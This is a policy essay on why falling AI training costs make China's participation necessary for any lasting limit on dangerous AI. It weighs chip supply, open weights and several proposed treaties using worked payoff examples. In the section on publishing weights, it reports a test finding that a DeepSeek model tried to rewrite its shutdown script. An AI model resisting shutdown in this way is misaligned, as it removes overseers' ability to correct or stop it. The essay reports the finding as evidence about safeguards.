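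The performance effect also weakens any fixed limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It acknowledges that models trained at that limit would become more capable as methods improve, so its draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

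### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the cost of the final training run. Developers first have to run experiments, some of them large, because many methods that work in small models fail in big ones. The formula also leaves out the cost of data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks they use to train models to act.

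Large training runs also require skilled engineers, and knowledge of good methods spreads unevenly. Mertens and colleagues found that even a single company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than fortyfold. The cost of expertise need not fall as fast as the compute needed for the final run. McGuire had heard that DeepSeek's model cost $500 million in total, about four times the price of the 3,800 chips in the example. A follower can save some of this money by using published methods and distilling other models, but it still needs people who can make the training run work.

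Running a trained model also takes compute, and the amount depends on how the owner wants to use it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. A few may be enough for a group that wants advice on building a weapon. A government that wants thousands of copies to write software, do research or serve the public needs many more chips, and reasoning models increase that number because they use more compute for each answer.

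The halving time could also change if AI does more of the research that makes AI efficient. Tadepalli modelled whether this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or researchers. It did in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the current rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the spread in outcomes than all other inputs combined. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration.

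None of these development costs falls on someone who copies published or stolen weights.

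## Why cheaper training makes the rival's participation necessary

The United States can keep a dangerous AI capability from others for as long as building it takes more chips than they can get without American permission. As training gets cheaper, fewer chips are enough, and eventually China can make that many itself. The case for including the rival in any lasting limit runs as follows:

1. Export controls reach only chips whose makers obey the leader. TSMC follows American rules, but Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers carry on without American permission.
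2. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year, by a factor of about 2.8 if it halves every eight months.
3. At some point, a training run for that capability needs fewer chips than the rival makes itself. A project in the rival's territory can then go ahead without using the leader's supply chain at all.
4. Later, the run needs fewer chips than the rival's customers can buy or rent, so third parties can do it too.
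5. From then on, the leader cannot close the gap by tightening its own rules, because the chips never pass through its hands. Short of sabotage or war, only the rival can restrict them.
6. A lasting limit therefore needs the rival to take part.

Export controls can still delay Chinese-made chips becoming sufficient, perhaps by years. To prevent that altogether, they would have to shrink Chinese chip production as fast as the compute requirement falls, but Epoch AI expects production to grow.

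A wrong estimate of how much compute a dangerous capability requires affects when the capability comes within reach more than it affects the conclusion that the rival must participate. If the requirement halves every eight months, a capability that initially needs ten times as much compute comes within reach about 27 months later. If it halves every 18 months, the delay is about five years.

### A million chips a year

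In the previous section's example, a dangerous capability at first requires 241,000 H100s running for 120 days, but only 3,800 four years later. If the rival makes a million comparable chips a year outside any agreement, an unauthorised project would need about 24% of a year's output at first and about 0.4% four years later.

| Years after the first run | Chips needed | Share of 1 million chips a year | Share of 12 million chips a year |
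|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241,000 | 24% | 2% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 3% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 3,800 | 0.4% | 0.03% |

A million is a realistic figure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Some of those Ascend chips depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei could still make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production.

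The assumption that the chips are comparable is more generous. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have slower memory and were designed to process users' prompts rather than train models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. Meituan reports more success with Chinese chips. If a project needed three times as many Chinese chips to do the same work, it would reach any given share of output about a year later.

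Chinese companies are already short of computing power, so they would notice the loss of a quarter of a year's chips, but foreign analysts might not. ChinaTalk estimates that China has between 560,000 and 1.1 million domestically made chips. The gap between those figures is more than twice the 241,000 chips needed at first and about 140 times the 3,800 needed later. To account for numbers that small, a government would need access to Huawei's factories and order books, which only the Chinese government has.

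### What China can do from outside an agreement

China could undermine a limit by training dangerous models, supplying others with chips and cloud services, publishing weights, or protecting other states from sanctions and inspection. BIS designed the chip controls mainly to prevent China from training such models.

Chinese AI developers have no close competitors outside the United States. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan notes that laboratories in the two countries build the vast majority of top models. The most powerful computing clusters are also in these countries. If only one country required safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use the other's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

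DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On paper, they equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly 20 times as many as the example requires after four years. DeepSeek wants the chips for running models, and leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. But if the software for Huawei's chips improves, a small part of one such site could eventually handle the whole training run.

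#### Selling chips abroad

China has barely begun to export AI chips. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 of them for training. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips and that the whole order has roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors.

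Malaysia may become a larger customer. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project. The government had not announced a decision, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted that the number of chips was unclear.

Even a small order could eventually matter. The training chips in the Egyptian bid have the computing power of about 700 H100s. If the compute requirement in the example kept halving every eight months, 700 H100s would be enough between five and six years after the first run.

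The United States responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by trying to assemble a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. If it refuses to sell chips to a third party, Huawei may fill the order, but outbidding Huawei gives the third party better chips, though on American terms. The superpowers faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, because each had to worry that the other would help any client it cut off.

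#### Publishing weights

Publishing a dangerous model's weights would let others use it without paying to train it. The Chinese company Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November 2026. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open model by number of parameters.

Some safeguards run on the developer's servers and do not come with the weights. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

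Observers have speculated since early 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, but the companies kept publishing them (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, 2026). *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would apply to models deployed abroad but not to foreign customers who query a model on Chinese servers. The commentary *No, China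 isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so now.

DeepSeek adopted its own rules in December. It will approve online service and the release of weights separately, so approval for one does not guarantee approval for the other. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy includes restrictions on releasing weights.

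China therefore has the means to restrict the publication of model weights, and some reasons of its own to do so. American companies such as Meta have published weights too, so a useful limit would have to bind both countries. This would be a much smaller commitment than a limit on training, and it would close the fastest route by which a dangerous model could spread. But a rule based on size would become outdated as methods improve.

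#### Protecting other states

China could also protect a state that was building a prohibited model. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it can veto binding sanctions, and it can trade with a country that others have cut off. Its help with nuclear weapons apparently saved Pakistan years of work.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the proposed halt to superintelligence, observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Few of those countries could risk defying the two powers acting together, but if China stayed out, a country under American pressure could turn to China instead.

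Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the collection on non-state actors, thinks efforts to deter or detect illicit AI activity are likely to succeed only if the major powers share a purpose. Without an agreement, Washington could not count on China's help against a reckless government, though China might not protect that government either, since a dangerous model could harm China too.

### Danger at the frontier

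The argument assumes that a capability stays dangerous as it gets cheaper. But if defenders use stronger models to fix the flaws that older models can exploit, the main danger may always come from the newest models, which need the most compute.

Pilz and colleagues offer some support for this view, concluding that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". On this view, denying China chips could work for much longer, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's.

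Stronger models may give much less protection against an engineered virus than against a cyberattack. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to respond early to capabilities that favour the attacker, and perhaps to restrict their spread.

China's participation also matters if the newest models are the dangerous ones. American companies will probably build those models first, and restricting China's chips does not make American models safer, so the United States would have to limit its own developers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the second-place country would catch up and then continue. By most estimates Chinese models are only months behind, so an American government that wanted to stop would soon need China to stop too.

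### Stopping others without the rival

A state with far stronger AI than its rivals might not need anyone's cooperation to stop others from building it. It could use its AI to search satellite images, financial records and intercepted messages for hidden projects, then disable them with cyberattacks. Governments have used sabotage this way before, notably against Iran's nuclear programme.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers produced about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the computing power of fewer than eight H100s for each. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A cluster of 3,800 chips is easier to find, but investigators would have to distinguish it from many others doing legitimate work.

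Sabotage might still hold back a small state for years. Against China, it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed power's data centres every time a new project appeared. The United States would also have to build the far stronger AI safely first, the step supporters of a halt most want to prevent.

China would probably not wait for that. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it. Other states with their own chips might then abandon their limits and join the race. A large American lead could create the same incentive, because Chinese leaders would know they had little time left to act.

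A sufficiently powerful AI might make all these problems manageable. But its owner would then be controlling other states by force and would have to maintain its advantage indefinitely. A government that chose this approach now would be gambling on technology that does not exist yet.

### Slowing the research

Governments could instead restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Governments would need to monitor a fairly small number of researchers, probably tens of thousands.

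If methods improve in proportion to research effort, which is a crude approximation, a fall in effort to 10% would lengthen an eight-month halving time to 80 months. After four years, the training run in the example would then need 159,000 chips, or 16% of the rival's output, instead of 3,800 chips, or 0.4%.

The United States could not achieve this alone. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. If American restrictions eliminated half of all research effort, the halving time in the same approximation would double to 16 months, and the run would need 30,000 chips after four years. Research limits are a poor substitute for a joint regime, though they could make one last longer.

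Some research would continue even under a joint ban. Researchers testing methods whose benefits appear only at large scale would need more chips and be easier to detect. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of these systems would be harder to find than human scientists, but monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

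### How long a joint regime could last

As training gets cheaper, a joint regime would eventually fail too. If the number of chips needed in the example kept halving every eight months, it would fall from 241,000 to eight in about ten years. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and the United States and China together could not keep track of every server in the world. The same fall would take 22 years with a halving time of 18 months, and four and a half years with Epoch AI's best guess of 3.6 months.

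Those dates assume that the rate of improvement stays constant far beyond the data. There may be a minimum amount of compute below which no method can produce the capability. Nobody knows where that minimum lies, and a government would be unwise to count on it being high enough to help.

The world's supply of AI chips is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 40. A regime would then have to account for far more chips and look for much smaller projects.

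The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects hardware held by states outside an agreement to matter less as chips break or become obsolete. Breakage would help limit what those states can train, but obsolescence does less to keep them from reaching a fixed level of capability. An H100 that no longer interests a frontier developer can still perform as many operations per second as when it was new, and training a model to that fixed level takes fewer operations each year.

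China's participation is therefore necessary only for a limited time. It becomes necessary when chips made outside American control are enough to develop the dangerous capability, and it stops being sufficient when almost anyone can get enough chips. In the example, it becomes necessary between 2026 and 2028, depending on how much foreign memory Huawei can get, and stops being sufficient about eight to ten years later.

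That could be enough time to do something useful. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments and leading developers use the period before a capability spreads to assess the danger and prepare defences. MIRI's researchers want time for work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. If a regime ended after ten years with neither defences nor progress on alignment, it would only have postponed the danger.

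### How many states have to join

An agreement can be worth having even if some states stay out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could slow dangerous projects elsewhere if it controlled the chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The team names the United States and China as necessary members, along with places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control crucial parts of the supply chain. It also considers recruiting any other country with a very large number of advanced chips vital.

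China's membership makes the largest difference. The team judges that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would monitor their own large clusters, so outsiders could not rent that hardware instead. Without China, the coalition would have much the same weakness as the present American controls, because Huawei could supply anyone the coalition refused.

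States outside the coalition could still cause trouble without making chips:

- They could hire researchers who wanted to escape the restrictions.
- They could host secret projects for members.
- Their companies could undercut those that paid for safety measures, which would give businesses elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining.
- Members would have to spend money monitoring them, a particular burden for small countries with limited intelligence services.

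MIRI's proposal would bring such states in with rewards, such as access to the coalition's computing power, and penalties, such as bans on importing outsiders' AI services. Members would also have to stop their citizens from assisting banned research abroad. The team wants membership to be at least as wide as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

MIRI argues that partial membership would be workable, but also that one reckless project outside the regime could make everyone else's restraint worthless. Both claims can be true only while such a project needs many more chips than non-members have. That may be the case for superintelligence, if it requires an enormous training run, but it is less likely for a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

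The number of necessary members therefore grows as training costs fall. In the example, only a few countries could host a project that needed 241,000 chips, but many more could host one that needed 3,800. If eight chips were enough, every government would have to enforce the rules in its own territory, and a government that refused could offer refuge to anyone.

Nuclear nonproliferation could tolerate a few exceptions more easily than an AI regime could. India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons outside the treaty without giving every other country a bomb. If a single state allowed a company to publish a dangerous model, the whole world could get it.

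Many other governments would also question what they gained from an agreement between two powers. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the collection on non-state actors, warns that rules focused narrowly on restriction could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. Qi proposes targeting specific dangerous uses while leaving room for economic development, and helping poorer countries build the institutions they need to manage AI. This help would cost the founding members money, but they would later depend on those governments to find small clusters and stop dangerous models from spreading.

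## What bargain could bring the rival in

Neither Washington nor Beijing can force the other into an agreement on AI. A state will sign, and keep complying, only if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. This condition, called the participation constraint, applies to both sides. Without an agreement, China can keep trying to catch up and the United States can keep racing from the lead, so terms generous enough for Beijing could still fail in Washington.

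### A worked example

Suppose winning a race to AGI is worth 100 to the winner and losing it is worth 10 to the loser. Racing has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, such as losing control of the system, that leaves both sides with 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If d is the chance of disaster and p is a state's chance of winning when there is no disaster, the state can expect racing to be worth

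V = (1 − d) × (100p + 10(1 − p))

A leader with a 70% chance of winning expects 0.8 × 73 = 58.4. The rival has a 30% chance and expects 0.8 × 37 = 29.6, so together they expect 88.

An agreement that cut the chance of disaster to 2% would leave the leader and the rival 107.8 to divide (98% of 110). Both would prefer it to racing if the leader got more than 58.4 and the rival more than 29.6. Racing would give them 88 in total, so the agreement would gain them 19.8.

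Now suppose that the leader pulls further ahead, so that its chance of winning rises to 90%.

| | Chances of 70% and 30% | Chances of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, value to the leader | 58.4 | 72.8 |
| Racing, value to the rival | 29.6 | 15.2 |
| Racing, both together | 88 | 88 |
| Agreement, both together | 107.8 | 107.8 |
| Gain from agreeing | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Leader's share in a deal both accept | 58.4–78.2 | 72.8–92.6 |
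| Rival's share in a deal both accept | 29.6–49.4 | 15.2–35.0 |

The wider lead lets the leader demand more and makes the rival settle for less, but their combined gain from agreeing stays the same. Unless there is a disaster, one state wins and the other loses, so their payoffs add up to 110 whoever is ahead.

A change in the lead could also break an agreement that both sides willingly signed. If they split the gain equally when the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the rival has 30%, the leader gets 68.3. If the leader's chance later rises to 90%, it would do better to leave and race, which has an expected payoff of 72.8. Only a deal that gives the leader between 72.8 and 78.2 would satisfy both states before and after the change.

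### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that both governments believe racing is dangerous. If both thought racing carried only a 2% chance of disaster, the same as the agreement, they would gain nothing by agreeing. If only the leader puts the risk of racing at 2%, it values racing at 71.5, and the gain from agreeing falls from 19.8 to 6.7. If only the rival has doubts, the gain falls to 13.1. The leader's doubts reduce the gain more because it expects more from a race that ends safely. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed halt to superintelligence, judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to one.

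The two sides must also roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. If each gives itself a 70% chance, each wants at least 58.4, and the agreement doesn't produce enough for both. No division satisfies both if each puts its own chance above about 64%.

Uncertainty makes it more likely that both governments will be optimistic about their odds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Both could be right, in which case openness would help the two governments agree on the odds, but speed would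 make a disaster more likely.

The example also assumes that an agreement preserves all the benefits of a safe race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice some of them. If it sacrificed more than about 18% of the benefits, the two states together would do better by racing.

But the example may understate how bad a disaster would be, since it values disaster at 0, only 10 points below losing the race. If disaster were worth −100 to each state, the gain from agreeing would rise from 19.8 to 55.8. Governments that take the risk of extinction seriously should therefore be willing to give up far more for an agreement than governments that imagine a bad industrial accident.

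Finally, the chance of disaster might depend on the size of the lead, though nobody knows whether a wider lead would raise or lower it overall. Belfield argues that a clear lead for the United States and its allies would reduce the pressure to race and leave more time for safety. If a wider lead cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the gain from agreeing would shrink to 8.8. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection on the AGI race, thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel a strategic desperation like the one that led Japan to war in 1941. If a wider lead raised the risk to 30%, the world would be more dangerous, but the gain from agreeing would grow to 30.8.

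### What the United States could offer

In the example, the two states can divide the value of an agreement in any proportion. Real governments have to divide it through concessions, some of which help the recipient much more than they hurt the giver.

#### Limits on American development

The most valuable concession the United States could offer China would probably be a limit on American developers. China cannot impose one by itself, and American progress is what it has most reason to fear. The limit would also benefit the United States by reducing its own risk of disaster.

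Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Under its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run would take a hundred days on about 290 H100s, which originally cost roughly $10 million in total. America's huge advantage in chips would then matter little for training, though it would still help American companies serve more users.

#### Chips or supervised computing power

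Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so the United States could sell them more chips. It could also let them rent chips in data centres where inspectors monitor their use. The United States would prefer renting because it could stop the service if China broke the agreement. For the same reason, China would value rented chips less than chips it owned.

Beijing may not want American chips as much as Chinese companies do. It has restricted those companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 since early 2026 while promoting domestic chips. An offer of more American chips could therefore satisfy DeepSeek or Alibaba but do little to persuade the Chinese government, which would have to sign the agreement.

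#### A share of the economic benefits

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes compensating countries that give up the most powerful AI. These countries could use advanced models through an online interface without having the underlying technology. That might appeal to a country with no leading AI developers, but China already has models close to the American frontier. It would probably want something else, such as access to markets or joint development between Chinese and American companies.

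Promising China a share of the profits from a future AGI would be less convincing, because once the United States had AGI, it would no longer need China's cooperation and could stop paying. According to Mueller, rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing but depend on good behaviour. Regular payments or services starting with the agreement would fit this advice better than a large reward at the end.

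#### Guarantees against domination

Chinese leaders may fear that losing the race would end their country's independence. How much they would value a guarantee against this depends on how likely they think it is. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection on the AGI race that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against its missiles. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade such a country.

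If Chinese leaders accept Fearon's argument, they have less need for a guarantee and less reason to stop racing. Suppose losing is worth 30 to China instead of 10. With a 30% chance of winning, China would value racing at 40.8 instead of 29.6, and would ask for more in an agreement. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, even when those beliefs are wrong. An unfounded fear of an American first strike could still lead China to attack.

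There are several ways to provide some reassurance:

- The two governments could promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Scher and colleagues include this in the opening stage of a possible path to their agreement.
- They could disclose their military doctrines, which Emery-Xu and colleagues think they might do without exposing the weapons themselves.
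- An American-led AI project could tell China when a large training run would take place and share edited safety results, as Belfield suggests.

None of these would require giving up much, but they might not achieve much alone. Mueller expects foreign governments to give more weight to actions than words when the two conflict. A promise not to dominate China would be hard to believe while the United States was racing to build the most powerful AI it could.

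#### Joint privileged status

China might also value a role in writing the rules. The Soviet Union had such a role under the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and the United States could offer China one while giving up little in chips or capabilities.

Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the theory that the superpowers colluded on nuclear weapons, and Tristan Volpe propose a similar arrangement for AI. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by giving them separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as keeping access to profitable markets.

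Marking military AI systems could reduce suspicion between the two powers, because each would have less reason to assume that every civilian AI project was secretly military. But such a cartel would not limit how powerful civilian models could become. If the main danger is losing control of an AGI that a company built for commercial use, marking military systems would not help much.

### Four proposals compared

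The main proposals combine these concessions in very different ways. They also ask very different things of China.

#### A joint halt

Scher and colleagues would give China the most formal power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of an executive council, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval, on site, for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's permission even for a run at the bottom of that range, which Scher and colleagues estimate 16 H100s could finish in about a week.

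China would have to accept the same limits on its own companies. Both countries would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision and restrict research into better AI methods. If either wanted to leave, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Some of these equal rules would affect China more. The agreement would restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, an area where China is further behind than it is in models. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of the machines that China most needs to make its own advanced chips. In return for a halt to American frontier training, China might have to accept lasting dependence on foreign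 chips.

The draft would let both countries keep using models they had already trained and would limit further training of each model to 10^23 FLOP. Letting them keep these models makes the agreement easier for businesses to accept, but it also preserves whatever lead American models have when the agreement begins. If the Chinese government expected to catch up within months, it would have a reason to delay signing.

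#### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, China would have to regulate its AI developers and track its chips to the satisfaction of an international agency before it could buy the most advanced chips. American developers would also follow safety rules, but with no fixed limit on how powerful their models could become.

Belfield answers the charge that the proposal would antagonise China by pointing out that it offers a way to loosen the export controls. This argument was stronger in 2024, when the controls cut China off from advanced chips more completely. Since January 2026, the United States has been willing to license H200s for China without asking for any such safety rules. The agreement would have to offer considerably better chips, or more reliable access to them, to give China a reason to accept inspection.

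Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies pool their resources in a joint project to build frontier AI, which would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. This makes the offer less attractive, since China might get better chips for following the rules while its competitors used the same rules to organise a stronger project. Belfield suggests that the project could later exchange information with China and accept some monitoring, which would be closer to arms control.

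#### A nuclear-style club

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their proposal NPT+, after the nuclear treaty. A few major powers would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading to other countries, and compensate the countries they excluded. The United States and China could keep building data centres with few restrictions.

Both governments could accept this more easily than a halt because neither would have to give up much. It would also need less intrusive inspection, since tracking goods that cross borders is easier than checking what a country does with them at home. But the two powers could keep racing each other. If the agreement cut the risk of disaster only from 20% to 15%, the gain in the earlier example would be 5.5 instead of 19.8.

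Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ could be enough if the danger stops growing as AI improves. That could happen if developers learned to make a class of powerful systems safe and had little to gain from building riskier ones. If the most dangerous systems keep offering large advantages, a club that lets its members build them will not be enough.

They also found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious problem for stricter proposals, because a halt to superintelligence would require the United States and China to do that. The lack of a precedent doesn't make a halt impossible, but its supporters need to explain why AI would be different. The best answer is probably that superintelligence could destroy the country that builds it, which is not true of most weapons.

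#### Nonproliferation with deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines nonproliferation with deterrence. The United States and China would share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from others, and each would deter the other from seeking dominance. Mueller cites the paper when discussing an unusual form of reassurance, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to preventive attack.

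If China and the United States could each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects, China would gain some power to stop an American bid for dominance without having to trust an American promise. In return, it would have to accept the same threat to its own projects. Deterrence would work mainly by making racing less attractive, because a state that was about to win might see its data centres sabotaged. This arrangement would not necessarily require a treaty.

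Mueller doubts that making American AI vulnerable would be simple. The industry is very large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Vulnerability would reassure China only if its leaders believed they could do enough damage to stop the United States. If they misread an ordinary project as a bid for dominance, the threat meant to keep the peace could start a conflict.

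#### How the terms differ

| Proposal | What China would get | What China would have to do | Limits on American development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt (Scher and colleagues) | An equal veto, easier chip purchases and an end to American frontier training | Stop its own frontier training, declare its clusters and restrict AI and chip research | The same strict limits as China |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | A path to the most advanced chips, but probably no founding membership | Follow certified safety rules and track its chips | Safety rules, without a fixed cap |
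| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | A place in the club and freedom to keep building | Keep the technology from spreading and follow norms for its use | Few |
| Deterrence with nonproliferation (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Some power to stop an American bid for dominance | Accept a similar threat to its own projects and help to stop proliferation | Fear of sabotage |

A joint halt would reduce the danger of a race the most, but it would also require both governments to give up the most. NPT+ is much easier to accept but leaves most of that danger in place. The two governments could start with something like NPT+ and add limits on training if they became more worried. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path that begins with joint declarations and confidence-building measures. Starting small would let each side learn whether the other keeps its promises, although AI might advance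 faster than the negotiations.

### If China insists on parity

China may refuse any agreement that makes its present disadvantage permanent. But in the example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would refuse an equal division, because it would get 53.9 from the division and expects 58.4 from racing.

The leader would accept equal shares if it estimated its chance of winning at below about 64%, or the risk of disaster at above about 26%. A more frightened American government could therefore offer China better terms. A wider American lead would have the opposite effect, because the leader would want more than half even if the rival was willing to settle for less.

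China might also hold out because it expects to catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Suppose China has a 30% chance of winning today but expects this to rise to 50%. It would want at least 44, the value of racing at even odds. The United States could concede that now and keep 63.8, which is still better than racing. But if the United States expected its own chance to rise to 90%, it would want at least 72.8, and no agreement could satisfy both. The possibility that both governments expect their odds to improve is a bigger obstacle than China's demand for parity.

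There are also different kinds of parity. China could have an equal vote while owning far fewer chips, or an equal limit on training while its best models remained slightly worse. A government that cares about status might accept the equal vote, but one that fears an attack would care more about what each side could do if the agreement collapsed. American negotiators would need to find out which kind of parity mattered most to Beijing before offering all of them.

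### If China keeps the chips and leaves

The United States could stop selling chips to China after a violation, but it could not easily recover the ones it had already sold. China might use them to improve its position and then leave the agreement.

Suppose the two sides divide the gain equally, so that China gets 39.5. If American chips raise its chance of winning a renewed race from 30% to 40%, racing becomes worth 36.8 to China, so it still does better by staying. At 50%, racing is worth 44 and China does better by leaving. The two options are equally good at a chance of about 44%. The United States would therefore have to limit how many chips it supplied at once, even if it thought China had signed sincerely.

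Selling chips in small batches would help keep China in the agreement, because China would lose future deliveries by leaving. Belfield argues that frontier developers need a steady supply of new chips, so the loss would matter most at the frontier. It would matter less for a fixed capability that old chips can still reach. Selling chipmaking machines is riskier because a factory can produce chips for many years, so Scher and colleagues would make the machines harder to sell than the chips.

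Engineers could also build chips that need regular electronic permission to keep working. Scher and colleagues suggest that several governments could control these permissions together, or that the United States and China could install switches to disable each other's large clusters. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough for use between states that might secretly try to break them.

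Such switches would make chips safer to supply, but China would find them less attractive because Washington might disable its computers during an unrelated crisis, such as a dispute over Taiwan. Giving both countries the same power would be fairer, but the United States would then have the same worry about its own data centres. Renting computing power in a third country might be easier to accept, because neither side would have to let the other control machines on its territory.

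The rule requiring a departing member to surrender its clusters would also be hard to enforce against China or the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. A nuclear power that had decided to restart the AI race would have little reason to hand over the machines it needed. The threat of losing future benefits is probably a stronger reason to stay than a promise to surrender the clusters on leaving.

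### If other states reject a two-power deal

An agreement that suited Washington and Beijing could look like a plan to keep everyone else behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that NPT+ would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They think compensation could reduce resentment, but that a hierarchy is probably unavoidable if only some countries can have the most powerful AI.

The joint halt would impose stricter limits on the two powers but also give them broad authority over other states. The council could amend the agreement for all members without their consent, while other governments could only make recommendations. The nuclear treaty lets its five privileged states veto amendments, but they can't rewrite it alone.

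The draft also allows members to sabotage or attack AI projects in countries that never joined, as a last resort. Scher and colleagues include safeguards, such as requiring the action to be proportionate and banning its use to seize territory. But the council would decide whether an attack had broken these rules, and either of its two founding members could veto a finding against itself. Smaller states could reasonably fear that the rules would not protect them from the founders, the two countries most able to attack them.

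The two founders could not simply ignore these objections. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere might last only a couple of years before another developer caught up. Some excluded states would also have considerable bargaining power, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control important parts of the chip supply chain. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state, but the draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

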